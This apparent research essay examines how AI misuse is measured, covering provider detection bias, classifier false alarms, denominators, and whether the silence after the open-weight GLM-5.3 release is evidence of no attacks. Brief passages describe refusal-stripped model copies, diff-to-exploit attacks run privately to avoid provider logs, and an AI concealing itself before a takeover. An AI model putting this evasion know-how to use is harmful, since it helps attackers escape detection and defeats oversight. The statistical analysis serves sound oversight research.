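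The OECD's incident monitor also covers the study, in an entry titled *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary describes "a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks" and says the shift disrupted critical infrastructure and contributed to major hacks. A sample of accounts chosen for their records can't establish a surge in attacks. Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but their main evidence is a change in the mix of accounts, which could occur whether that number was rising or falling.

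Guru and colleagues measured this change with a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the threat the attacker poses, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. An account can score highly even if nobody has identified a victim, because the score is meant to show how concerning a case is, not whether the attack will succeed. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. They concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

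Better detection would explain the whole rise if Anthropic had become two and a half times as good at finding and documenting accounts that are medium-risk or higher, but no better with low-risk ones. For every 100 accounts in the first six months, 34 were medium-risk or higher and 66 were low-risk. With that improvement, there would be 85 riskier accounts and the same 66 low-risk ones, so the riskier share would be 56 percent even if the attackers hadn't changed. That would be a large improvement for half a year, so detection probably doesn't explain all of the rise, but a smaller improvement could still explain a good part of it.

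Guru and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence that attackers' behavior actually changed. Use of Claude to find accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9 percent, while use for phishing fell by 8.6 percent. This fits their view that attackers are relying on AI at later stages of a break-in. But the evidence comes from the same accounts, so better detection of misuse at those stages would produce the same pattern. The risk score also draws on the company's safety classifiers, which are models that look for signs of misuse, so updating the classifiers could change both which accounts enter the sample and how they score.

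This problem will get worse because Anthropic has used the study to expand its classifiers to catch more of the techniques associated with high scores. If the expansion works, the next sample should contain a larger share of high-risk accounts even if attackers don't change their behavior.

The telecom company Verizon had already used most of the same data in its annual Data Breach Investigations Report, released on May 19, 2026 (*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026). Verizon's version covered 793 attackers over 11 months (Munera, *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Guru and colleagues later added a twelfth month. In Verizon's version, fewer than 1 percent of the attackers, or at most seven, were rated high or critical risk.

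If the ratings stayed the same between the two versions, nearly all the accounts rated "medium risk or higher" were medium-risk, and the rise from 33 to 56 percent came from growth in that category. Verizon's analysts also checked how novel the requested techniques were. For the median technique, 55 known pieces of malware could already do the same thing, and fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. They concluded that AI mostly helped attackers automate and scale up familiar methods. The two reports cover largely the same accounts, but readers could easily come away from them with opposite impressions.

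### OpenAI's count of networks

OpenAI has mostly published selected cases, sometimes with a running count of the networks it has disrupted. In October 2024, it said it had thwarted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks so far that year (The Washington Times, 2024). A year later, it put the number at over 40 since it began publishing threat reports in February 2024.

The difference between the two figures isn't the number of new networks in between, because both figures are minimums. The 2025 figure also covers networks that OpenAI had "disrupted and reported", so it depends on how many cases the company decides to publish as well as how many it finds.

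Cases vary greatly in size. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes seven. One involves a single ChatGPT account whose user had links to Chinese law enforcement and described influence operations with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. Another involves a group of ChatGPT accounts and an API customer behind a fake dating agency that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month.

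An operation described as "disrupted" may also still be running. The user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the account, but that may not have stopped the operation.

OpenAI acknowledges that it knows little about the effects. Its main evidence for the size of the dating scam was what the scammers typed, which it could not verify. It also warns that fragmentary evidence makes it difficult to compare the scams it has disrupted. Outsiders, who don't have OpenAI's access to the chat logs, have little hope of comparing those scams with one run on a private copy of Llama.

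OpenAI's later reports have continued to focus on individual cases. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two operations. All of these concern political influence, but that reflects what OpenAI chose to write about and is not evidence that influence operations had become more common than fraud.

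Anthropic also publishes case studies. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity Anthropic has found. Anthropic's published total includes everything from fraud to regional violations. Ordinary misuse, such as a small-time scammer using AI to improve a phishing email, is part of that total, but no published figure isolates it.

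It is easy to read too much into an absence of cases. In the same report, none of the misuse involved Claude Fable or the Mythos-class models, apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which somebody used Claude's answers to train another model. Anthropic points out that these models have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks, which may well be why there were no other cases. But without knowing how much people used each model, and who had access, we can't tell how many cases to expect if the safeguards made no difference.

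OpenAI's headline figure of 40 networks and Anthropic's of 11.4 million accounts differ by a factor of nearly 300,000 because the companies count different things over different periods. The figures don't show whether people misuse Claude more than ChatGPT.

### Why most alarms can be false

Providers can't read every conversation, so they rely on automated detectors. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes running several classifiers at once during a conversation, each built to detect a specific type of violation. When misuse is rare, most of the alarms from even an excellent detector are false.

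Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is misuse. A detector catches 99 percent of misuse and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everything else. Out of 10 million conversations:

- 1,000 are misuse, and the detector flags 990 of them.
- 9,999,000 are innocent, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

The detector therefore flags 10,989 conversations, of which 990, or about 9 percent, are misuse. It rarely flags an innocent conversation, but there are so many innocent conversations that false flags outnumber correct ones by ten to one.

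In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of misuse that the detector catches and *f* the share of innocent use that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are right = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on the base rate. The same detector gives very different results on services with different amounts of misuse:

| Base rate | Correct flags per 10 million conversations | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
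|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99,000 | 9,900 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |

Catching more misuse barely improves the share of flags that are correct. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about 9 percent of flags would be correct even if the detector caught every case. Cutting false alarms to 0.01 percent of innocent use would raise this to 50 percent. Adding more classifiers can lower the share. If ten classifiers each wrongly and independently flagged 0.1 percent of innocent conversations, together they would flag about 1 percent of them. With the same 990 correct flags, only about 1 in 100 flags would be correct.

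In the first example, there are 1,000 cases of misuse but almost 11,000 flags, so using a provider's flags to count misuse would give a figure about eleven times too high. The count would also depend mostly on the amount of innocent use. If innocent use doubled and misuse stayed the same, the number of flags would nearly double. The same would happen if the provider made its detector slightly stricter and the false-alarm rate rose from 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

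Anthropic hasn't published the base rate or its detectors' error rates, so the calculation doesn't show that most of its bans are wrong. A company can also check a flag before it bans anyone. Suppose a second detector, just as accurate as the first, examines the 10,989 flagged conversations. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's, it will confirm 980 of the 990 real cases and about 10 of the 9,999 false ones, so 99 percent of the confirmed flags will be right.

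In practice, the two detectors' mistakes are often related. A security tester a company has hired to break into its own network asks for much the same help as a criminal, so both detectors may well flag the tester wrongly, as may a human reviewer who sees only the chat. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic now sends some of this work through a verification program so that defenders can keep using its models.

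## How far can unequal detection distort the comparison?

False alarms make a provider's count of misuse too high, and missed cases make it too low. Missed cases can distort a comparison between channels more, because a company that logs every request and an outsider studying use on private computers will miss very different shares of the misuse. Nobody knows what those shares are, so the next example uses invented numbers to show how large the distortion could be.

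### An invented example

A gated service has 100 million users, and 1 in every 10,000 misuses it. The company detects 20 percent of these misusers. An open-weight model has 5 million users, and 10 in every 10,000 misuse it, but only 1 percent of these misusers ever come to anyone's attention. Each misuser counts as one case.

| Invented figures | Gated service | Open-weight model | Gated ÷ open |
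|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 5 million | 20 |
| Misusers per 10,000 users | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| True cases | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 |
| Share detected | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| Recorded cases | 2,000 | 50 | 40 |
| Recorded cases per million users | 20 | 10 | 2 |

Users of the open-weight model are ten times as likely to misuse it as users of the gated service are to misuse that service. Yet the gated service has 40 times as many recorded cases, and twice as many per user. It does have more actual misusers in total, despite its lower rate of misuse, because it has so many more users.

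The lead of 40 to 1 is the product of three ratios: 20 for users, 0.1 for the base rate and 20 for detection. Dividing by the number of users removes only the first. The other two multiply to 2, so because of the difference in detection, the side with a tenth of the base rate still shows twice as many detected cases per user.

The usual statistical check, a confidence interval, does not reveal this distortion because it accounts only for chance variation in the counts. Here, the 95 percent interval for the ratio of recorded rates runs from about 1.5 to 2.6, so people appear to misuse the gated service more. With ten times as many users in both channels, the interval would narrow around the same misleading ratio.

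If the gated service improved its detection rate from 20 to 40 percent, the ratio of its recorded cases to the open model's would rise to 80 to 1, even though people were using both models the same way as before.

### The break-even rule

A recorded rate is the base rate times the detection probability. Dividing the gated channel's recorded rate by the open channel's gives:

ratio of recorded rates = ratio of base rates × detection ratio

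The detection ratio is the gated channel's detection probability divided by the open channel's. Rearranging gives the quantity that people usually want:

ratio of base rates = ratio of recorded rates ÷ detection ratio

If the two ratios on the right are equal, which is the break-even point, the base rates are equal and all of the observed difference comes from detection. If the detection ratio is higher, the ranking of the channels reverses. In the example, the gated service's recorded rate is twice as high, so the base rates are equal if its misuse is twice as likely to be detected as misuse of the open model, whether the probabilities are 20 and 10 percent or 2 and 1 percent. The detection ratio in the example is 20, so the true ratio of base rates is 2 ÷ 20, or 1 to 10.

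The same rule works for total cases. A lead of 40 to 1 in recorded cases disappears at a detection ratio of 40.

Because the rule needs only the ratio, a researcher who knows neither detection probability can still report what the data would mean under different assumptions. For the invented example, the report would look like this:

| Detection ratio, gated to open | Base rates, gated to open | True cases, gated to open |
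|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 80 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 40 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 5 | 1 to 2.5 | 8 to 1 |
| 20 | 1 to 10 | 2 to 1 |
| 40 | 1 to 20 | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 1 to 50 | 1 to 2.5 |

Readers who disagree about the detection ratio can still agree on what each value implies. A reader who is confident that the ratio is between 5 and 50 can conclude that the open-weight model has the higher base rate, even though that range is wide. One who thinks it could be anywhere from 1 to 5 can't rank the base rates, but can conclude that the gated service has more cases in total.

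No detection probability can exceed 100 percent, so a detection ratio of 100 is possible only if at most 1 percent of open-weight misuse is recorded. A ratio of 20 requires at most 5 percent. A very high ratio therefore implies that nearly all open-weight misuse goes unrecorded. That's plausible for phishing emails but less so for fake nudes, which victims often see and report whatever tool made them.

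The ratio may not always be above 1, because gated providers miss some misuse in their own logs, as OpenAI did with AkiraBot until outside researchers reported it, and some people who modify open-weight models publicly announce what they have made. Detection depends on the kind of misuse as well as the channel, so separate tables for fraud, hacking and sexual images would be more informative than one for misuse in general. Researchers could narrow the range by measuring detection directly, for example with planted test cases.

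The counts need a separate correction for innocent people before anyone applies the rule. If half of the gated service's 2,000 recorded misusers had done nothing wrong, and all 50 in the open-weight count were guilty, the corrected rates would be equal. Any detection ratio above 1 would then mean that the open-weight model had the higher base rate.

### Surveillance bias in hospitals

Doctors face the same problem when they compare hospitals by how many patients develop blood clots. Clots in deep veins often cause no symptoms, so a hospital that scans all its patients finds clots that other hospitals miss and appears to have worse results. Medical researchers call this surveillance bias.

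*Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a 2026 systematic review, shows how much recorded rates can depend on testing. In groups of patients whom doctors tested only when they suspected a clot, 5.5 percent had one on record. Doctors recorded clots in 15.1 percent of a group scanned on the seventh day after admission and in 20.7 percent of a group scanned twice a week in intensive care. Clots therefore appeared nearly four times as common in the most closely monitored group as in patients tested only on suspicion.

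Each of the two higher figures comes from a single group of patients, who may also have been at greater risk. *DVT Surveillance Program in the ICU* reduces this problem by comparing the same intensive care unit before and during a program of routine scans. Doctors found 18 deep-vein clots before the program and 78 during it. They found 22 clots in patients' lungs before and 21 during, which suggests that the patients hadn't become four times as prone to clotting. Of the 78 deep-vein clots, 47 needed treatment, compared with nine of the earlier 18, so the additional clots weren't all trivial.

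Scans can also help hospitals estimate the detection ratio. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis* cites a study of trauma patients who had weekly scans, in which doctors had not suspected 86 percent of the clots that the scans found. Testing on suspicion alone would therefore have found about one in seven of those clots, a detection ratio of about seven. If a hospital that scanned weekly recorded three times as many clots per patient as one that tested only on suspicion, its true rate would probably still be lower than the other hospital's.

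Researchers comparing AI models have a harder task because nobody can scan a random sample of private computers for misuse that the usual records miss. The lung clot example suggests that it would help to compare open and gated models on a harm that people are equally likely to notice with either, although investigators would still have to identify the model used.

### When the count is zero

Detection matters most when a channel has no recorded cases of misuse. In autumn 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 became a test of how to interpret such an absence.

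Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released them under the permissive MIT license, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. On September 29, researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, published *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concluded from laboratory tests that the model's weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors.

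Lambert replied on October 6 that an open-weight Claude Mythos would have been more or less fine. He argued that people who feared open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction that current open models would cause unprecedented harm by crippling computer infrastructure. After GLM-5.3's quiet first month, he thought this prediction was likely to fail. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

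*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Lambert's post also pointed out that, according to public information, closed models, not open ones, caused most known AI-assisted attacks. In the same post, Lambert admitted that he had a lot to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer would take years.

The point about closed models compares recorded cases, so the break-even rule applies to it. Much of the public information comes from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which can search their own logs for attacks. If an attack through a closed model were ten times as likely to reach the public record as one through an open model, equal numbers of attacks would produce ten times as many documented cases for closed models.

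Blanco raises the objection that attackers may have used GLM-5.3 without anyone linking their attacks to it, so a lack of evidence of such attacks doesn't show that none happened. Saxe had already warned that open-weight models would let attackers look for unknown flaws "in the shadows".

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that criminals who use open weights to hack people would do visible damage, and society could respond, whereas a hostile AI planning a takeover would try to stay hidden until it was too late to stop it. The damage is visible in ransomware attacks, because the attackers demand a ransom, but not in quiet intrusions by spies.

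### How much silence tells us

This disagreement is partly about a number, the chance that an attack becomes publicly linked to the model. Let *L* be the number of serious attacks with GLM-5.3 that we would expect in some period if the warnings were right. Let *q* be the chance that somebody discovers a given attack, traces it to GLM-5.3 and makes that public. We would then expect *Lq* known attacks. If the attacks are independent of one another, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The probability of no known attacks is:

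probability of silence = exp(−*Lq*)

Suppose *L* is 20. If *q* is 0.02, the expected number of known attacks is 0.4 and the probability of silence is 67 percent, so silence is the most likely result even though the warnings were right. If *q* is 0.5, the expected number is ten and the probability of silence is under 0.01 percent, so silence would be almost conclusive evidence that the warnings were wrong.

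| Chance that an attack is discovered and traced (*q*) | Probability of silence if *L* = 20 | Value of *L* that gives silence a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 300 |
| 2% | 67% | 150 |
| 5% | 37% | 60 |
| 10% | 14% | 30 |
| 20% | 2% | 15 |
| 50% | under 0.01% | 6 |

The last column gives an approximate upper limit on the number of attacks, roughly 3 ÷ *q*, found by setting the probability of silence to 5 percent and solving for *L*. If investigators trace half of all attacks, silence makes a total above about six hard to believe. If they trace one in 50, silence is compatible with as many as 150 attacks.

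When *q* is above zero, finding no attacks is always some evidence against an alarming forecast, though it may be very weak. The maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore strictly wrong. Suppose someone considers forecasts of 20 attacks and two attacks equally likely. If *q* is 0.02, finding none should lower the probability they give the forecast of 20 from 50 percent to 41 percent. If *q* is 0.5, that probability should fall to about 1 in 8,000.

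An attack can be very public and still have a low *q*, because someone has to trace it to a model as well as discover it. If people discover 90 percent of attacks but can trace only 5 percent of those to a model, *q* is 4.5 percent and the probability of silence is 41 percent. In late October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions. Lambert mentions the case without linking it to any model, and cautions that crypto hacks had long been common.

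The formula also assumes that investigators have an independent chance of tracing each attack. If one gang carried out all 20 attacks with the same hidden setup, investigators might trace all of them or none. With *q* at 0.5, the probability of tracing none would then be 50 percent rather than under 0.01 percent.

A large enough rise in hacking would be noticeable without tracing individual attacks. Suppose criminals normally carry out 1,000 serious breaches in a period of this length. Even if the number varied only by chance, swings of about 30 either way would be routine, so nobody would notice 20 additional attacks in the total, but 200 would stand out. The lack of an obvious surge is therefore good evidence that the infrastructure crisis Lambert argued against didn't happen, but it doesn't show whether the acceleration he expected did.

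### The time lag

Lambert's first post appeared about 40 days after Z.ai was due to release the weights. Blanco recounts that within days several developers published copies with the refusals removed, so attackers could have started quickly. But investigators need time to discover an attack, work out what happened and publish.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that attackers carry out 20 attacks spread evenly over the 40 days and that investigators will eventually trace half of them. If tracing were immediate, the probability that investigators had traced no attacks by day 40 would be under 0.01 percent. Now suppose that tracing takes four months on average, with exponentially distributed delays. By day 40, investigators will have traced only about 15 percent of the attacks they will eventually trace. The effective value of *q* falls from 0.5 to about 0.075, and the probability that they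 have traced none rises to 22 percent.

Real reporting delays vary a lot. Anthropic's misuse report covers December 2025 to August 2026, so it could include misuse from about eight months before the end of that period. By contrast, a security company published details of an attack within three days of observing it on October 25. A lack of reports becomes stronger evidence that no misuse occurred as the months pass, provided that investigators keep looking and can still recover traces of attacks, but waiting doesn't help if an attack leaves no trace of the model.

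### The October disclosures

About two weeks after Lambert's first post, software developers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that some people called the month "Black October". The best known were two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Together called PHP2Shell, they could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) relays an estimate that they affected more than 70 percent of the internet. *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that another flaw, in the code-hosting software GitLab, received the maximum severity score and affected versions going back 12 years. Disclosures continued after October. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) describes a further PHP flaw that became public two days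 after the PHP2Shell patches and still had no official fix on November 19.

Lambert reconsidered his argument on October 30 and conceded that "fine" might not be the right word for a forced, expensive change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had soberly predicted a period of instability. His main remaining defense was that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI, a research group, had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, but a criminal would still have had to get people to visit the site.

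The disclosures might seem to break the silence. But a disclosure means that somebody found a flaw, not that an attacker used it, and the history of PHP2Shell shows that the original discovery did not depend on GLM-5.3's weights. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the dates:

- In 2024, a PHP developer found the first signs of one of the flaws, but nobody could find a practical way to exploit it.
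- On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP.
- On August 11, a Calif researcher reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem. This was three days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.
- On August 24, the security firm Wiz sent its own report, a few days before Z.ai was due to release the weights.
- On October 21, PHP released the patches.

Calif used OpenAI's gated model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, and Wiz used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Silcock. PHP2Shell isn't a case of gated misuse either, because both firms were looking for flaws so that PHP could fix them.

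Attackers later exploited the flaws. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patches. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been available for about seven weeks. The PHP Foundation dates the leak that disrupted the planned disclosure to October 20, so whoever made the attempt probably didn't learn of the flaws from that leak. They could have found the flaws with an open-weight model, a gated one or no model at all, and the date fits all three equally well.

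The attack that a security company observed on October 25 left more evidence. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that a suspected Chinese group took full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, three of them in a network affiliated with the US government. The attacker began with about 19,000 firewalls with management pages exposed to the internet and narrowed these to 240 targets. Investigators from the Israeli firm Dream found that the attacker had installed Claude Code. They also found a hacking tool set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi, two Chinese open-weight model families. The style and consistency of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI had helped write them.

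This is good evidence that the attacker used AI but poor evidence about which model mattered. Finding Claude Code doesn't show that Claude wrote the attack, and the configured tool doesn't show whether the attacker ran the Chinese models privately or through a host. The traces Dream found don't point to GLM-5.3. A database would count the case as gated if it listed only Claude, or as open if it listed only DeepSeek and Kimi. The case belongs in the unattributed share until someone establishes what each model did.

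Silcock describes another way AI can help attackers, which would be particularly hard to trace with open-weight models. When a software project releases a security patch, an attacker can ask a language model to compare the old and new code, work out what the patch fixed and write an attack on systems that haven't installed it. Someone who does this on a private copy of GLM-5.3 leaves no record with a model provider. The attack may be visible on the victim's server without any sign that AI wrote it.

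The wave of disclosures may reflect surveillance bias. People and AI systems were searching old code much more intensively than before, so they would have found more flaws even if programmers had made no new mistakes. The GitLab flaw affected 12 years of releases before developers fixed it in October. PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities between July 1 and October 21, and also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The team attributes the growth in reports to AI-assisted research. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities is therefore weak evidence of how many attackers are using AI, and even weaker evidence of which models they prefer.

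The disclosures still matter to Lambert's argument because they make a high value of *L* more plausible. Calif and OpenAI used AI to find a practical attack where PHP's developers had seen only a theoretical one, and attackers with comparable models could presumably do the same. But the disclosures barely raise *q* for someone who works on private hardware. Together, these points are reasons to worry more about attacks with open-weight models and to be less reassured by the absence of known ones. This seems close to Lambert's change of mind, although he did not put it in these terms.

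Disputes like this are easier to settle when people specify in advance what they expect. Lambert quotes warnings of a "disaster", "chaos" or "severe" fallout, with no number of attacks or date, and he clarified what he meant by "fine" only after the disclosures. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on October 15, instead sets out nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur. A comparable forecast for GLM-5.3 would give the expected number of attacks, a deadline and the chance that investigators trace each one, so both sides would know beforehand how much an absence of reported attacks should change their minds.

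## What should misuse be divided by?

Even with perfect detection, anyone comparing channels would still have to choose a denominator, and the choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose that researchers find every case of misuse on a gated API and among people who run an open-weight model on their own computers:

| Invented figures | API | Local use | Local ÷ API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
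| Accounts or users | 10 million | 500,000 | 0.05 |
| Tokens | 10 trillion | 2 trillion | 0.2 |
| Cases per million accounts or users | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| Cases per trillion tokens | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |

Local use is twice as bad per user and half as bad per token. Both calculations are correct. They disagree because the average local user gets through 4 million tokens and the average API account only 1 million. In general:

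cases per token = cases per user ÷ tokens per user

Dividing by tokens instead of users reverses the ranking when the channel with more cases per user has an even larger lead in tokens per user. Here, local use has twice as many cases per user and four times as many tokens per user, so it has half as many cases per token.

An official who wants to know how common misusers are in each channel needs the rate per user. A company that hosts models needs the rate per token to estimate how much misuse to expect in the next trillion tokens it serves.

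The example also compares accounts with people, a common mismatch. If the API's customers hold two accounts each on average, there are only 5 million customers. If the 1,000 cases also involve 1,000 different people, the API has 200 misusers per million people, the same as local use.

### The candidates

| Denominator | Who measures it | What it misses | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | The service's operator | Idle accounts and people with many accounts; private copies have no accounts | The share of one service's accounts that misuse it |
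| Active users | The operator; for local use, only surveys | How much each person uses the model | The share of people who misuse a channel |
| Requests | The operator, host or gateway | Private use; the size of each request | The share of chats or calls that are misuse |
| Tokens | The operator, host or gateway | Private use; repeated processing of the same text | Misuse relative to the amount of text processed |
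| Downloads | The hosting site | Copies from elsewhere; anything that happens after the download | How widely a model has spread |
| Running servers | Companies that scan the internet | Machines that outsiders can't reach; the number of users per machine | The share of visible servers set up for misuse |
| Modified versions | The hosting site and researchers | How often anyone uses each version | The supply of versions built for misuse |
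| App installs | App stores and analytics firms | Websites; deleted apps; the model behind the app | The reach of an app, such as one that "nudifies" photos |

People ask four questions about misuse, and most of these denominators help answer only how many cases occur per unit of use. The total number of cases and the average harm per case don't depend on any of these denominators. Counts of downloads and modified versions help a little in judging whether closing a channel would prevent harm, because a widely copied model stays available after a site removes it. But they don't show how many people would switch to an alternative.

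### Users of chatbots

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of whom pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report from December 2026. In early November, ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with one of the company's product leads, reported that ChatGPT had gained 200 million users in the previous two months. A misuse rate calculated in November using September's user total would therefore have been about a fifth too high.

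A weekly total is also a poor match for misuse figures that cover six months. Someone who opens ChatGPT once a month appears in only about a quarter of the weekly totals, but could be counted as a misuser at any point in the six months. Dividing six months of misusers by one week of users therefore overstates the share of people who misuse the service.

The numerator and denominator may also cover different products. The usage data in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) cover only individual plans, from the free version to Pro. The spam tool AkiraBot reached OpenAI's models through the API. A misuse rate that counted AkiraBot but used these data for the denominator would include the spammer but none of the honest API customers.

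For some kinds of misuse, the number of people is the wrong denominator. A count of fake images, for example, is more naturally divided by the number of images made than by the number of people who chat. ChatGPT users make 1.5 billion images a week, according to ClawBeat.

No comparable figures exist for other channels. Anthropic doesn't publish its number of accounts, and nobody has a register of people who run models at home. Hugging Face (2026) reports that it grew to 13 million users in 2025. But some of them upload models or datasets and never run a model locally, and other people download models without logging in.

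### Tokens and requests

The best public data comparing open and gated models come from OpenRouter, a gateway that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one API. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests from December 2025 to November 2026. Open-weight models processed 31 percent of the tokens in the first week of that period and 78 percent in the week of November 23. But they are much cheaper, so gated models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of the spending.

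Suppose investigators found equal numbers of misuse cases involving open and gated models on OpenRouter in late November. Gated models would then have about three and a half times as many cases per token as open models, but open models would have nearly three times as many per dollar.

Counting requests instead of tokens also changes the result. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) summarizes a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. According to Mozilla, the five models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in June were all open-weight, but Google had 28.7 percent of requests, and Anthropic and OpenAI together had about another 20 percent. These are shares by company, and Google and OpenAI also release open weights, so they don't give the exact share of gated models. They are still good evidence that open models' lead in tokens did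 not extend to requests.

The main reason for the gap is the growth of AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task. In October 2026, the average request from an account key that OpenRouter classed as agentic carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a key it classed as human. By November, agentic keys produced 79 percent of tokens but only 21 percent of requests. (OpenRouter classifies keys by how they behave, so a person may be closely supervising an "agentic" one.)

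A channel that is popular for coding agents will show less misuse per token than one that is popular for chat, even if the same proportion of people misuse each. An agent typically sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so fixing a bug can add the same file to the token count dozens of times, whereas a fraudster may need only one short request to write a phishing email.

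Tokens on OpenRouter rose 25-fold in a year. If recorded misuse had risen tenfold over the same period, the rate per token would have fallen by 60 percent.

Journalists sometimes confuse tokens with requests. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* gives the platform's weekly "call volume" as 210 trillion tokens. A call is a request, and 210 trillion tokens could be about 2.4 billion requests of the average size for agents, or 60 billion of the average size for humans.

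### Who uses OpenRouter

OpenRouter's customers are not a representative sample of AI users. Its data leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly, people whose companies buy from Anthropic, and anyone running a model at home. Companies host the open-weight models that people use through OpenRouter, so the 78 percent is a share of hosted use on one platform and can't serve as the denominator for misuse on private machines.

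*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) describes the customers in an earlier study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z. OpenRouter served millions of developers and other users, and more than half of the use came from outside the United States. The researchers inferred location from billing details, so a company with staff in ten countries could be counted in only one.

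Aubakirova and colleagues saw only metadata, such as the time of a request, the model and the number of tokens. For the content, they relied on a classifier that had sorted about 0.25 percent of prompts by topic. OpenRouter ran it only on the prompts of users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The classifier's categories include programming, translation and roleplay, but not misuse, and someone planning a fraud has a good reason to turn down the discount. The data therefore can't provide the numerator, a count of misuse.

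In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered using OpenRouter's figures to measure how much people use open models, but decided against it because they judged that its user base was too limited and its figures favored models with no API elsewhere. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* raises a related objection to the earlier OpenRouter study, which found that small models were losing share. People can run small models on their own hardware, so a gateway's figures are a poor measure of their use.

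The mix of customers can also change. On November 16, 2026, Hugging Face began sending the language-model requests it handles for its users through OpenRouter (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*). Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 73 percent in the week before the switch to 78 percent in the week after. Some of that increase may have come from Hugging Face's users, who were probably using open models already.

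The numbers are different on a second gateway, run by the web hosting company Vercel. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026) reports that open-weight models had 11 percent of the gateway's tokens in April and 36 percent in July, when they had only 8.6 percent of spending. These figures count only four developers' models as open-weight (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so they leave Qwen and Llama out of the open-weight share. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a share of 56 percent for August, but this covers only the tokens on one company's gateway, which the headline doesn't mention.

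Open-weight models' share of usage on Vercel's gateway grew fivefold in four months. With growth this fast, dividing misuse cases from one period by the usage share from another can give a rate that is several times too high or too low, depending on which periods are chosen.

### Downloads

Download counts are the most common denominator for models that people run themselves, but they are a much less accurate measure of how many people use a model than they appear.

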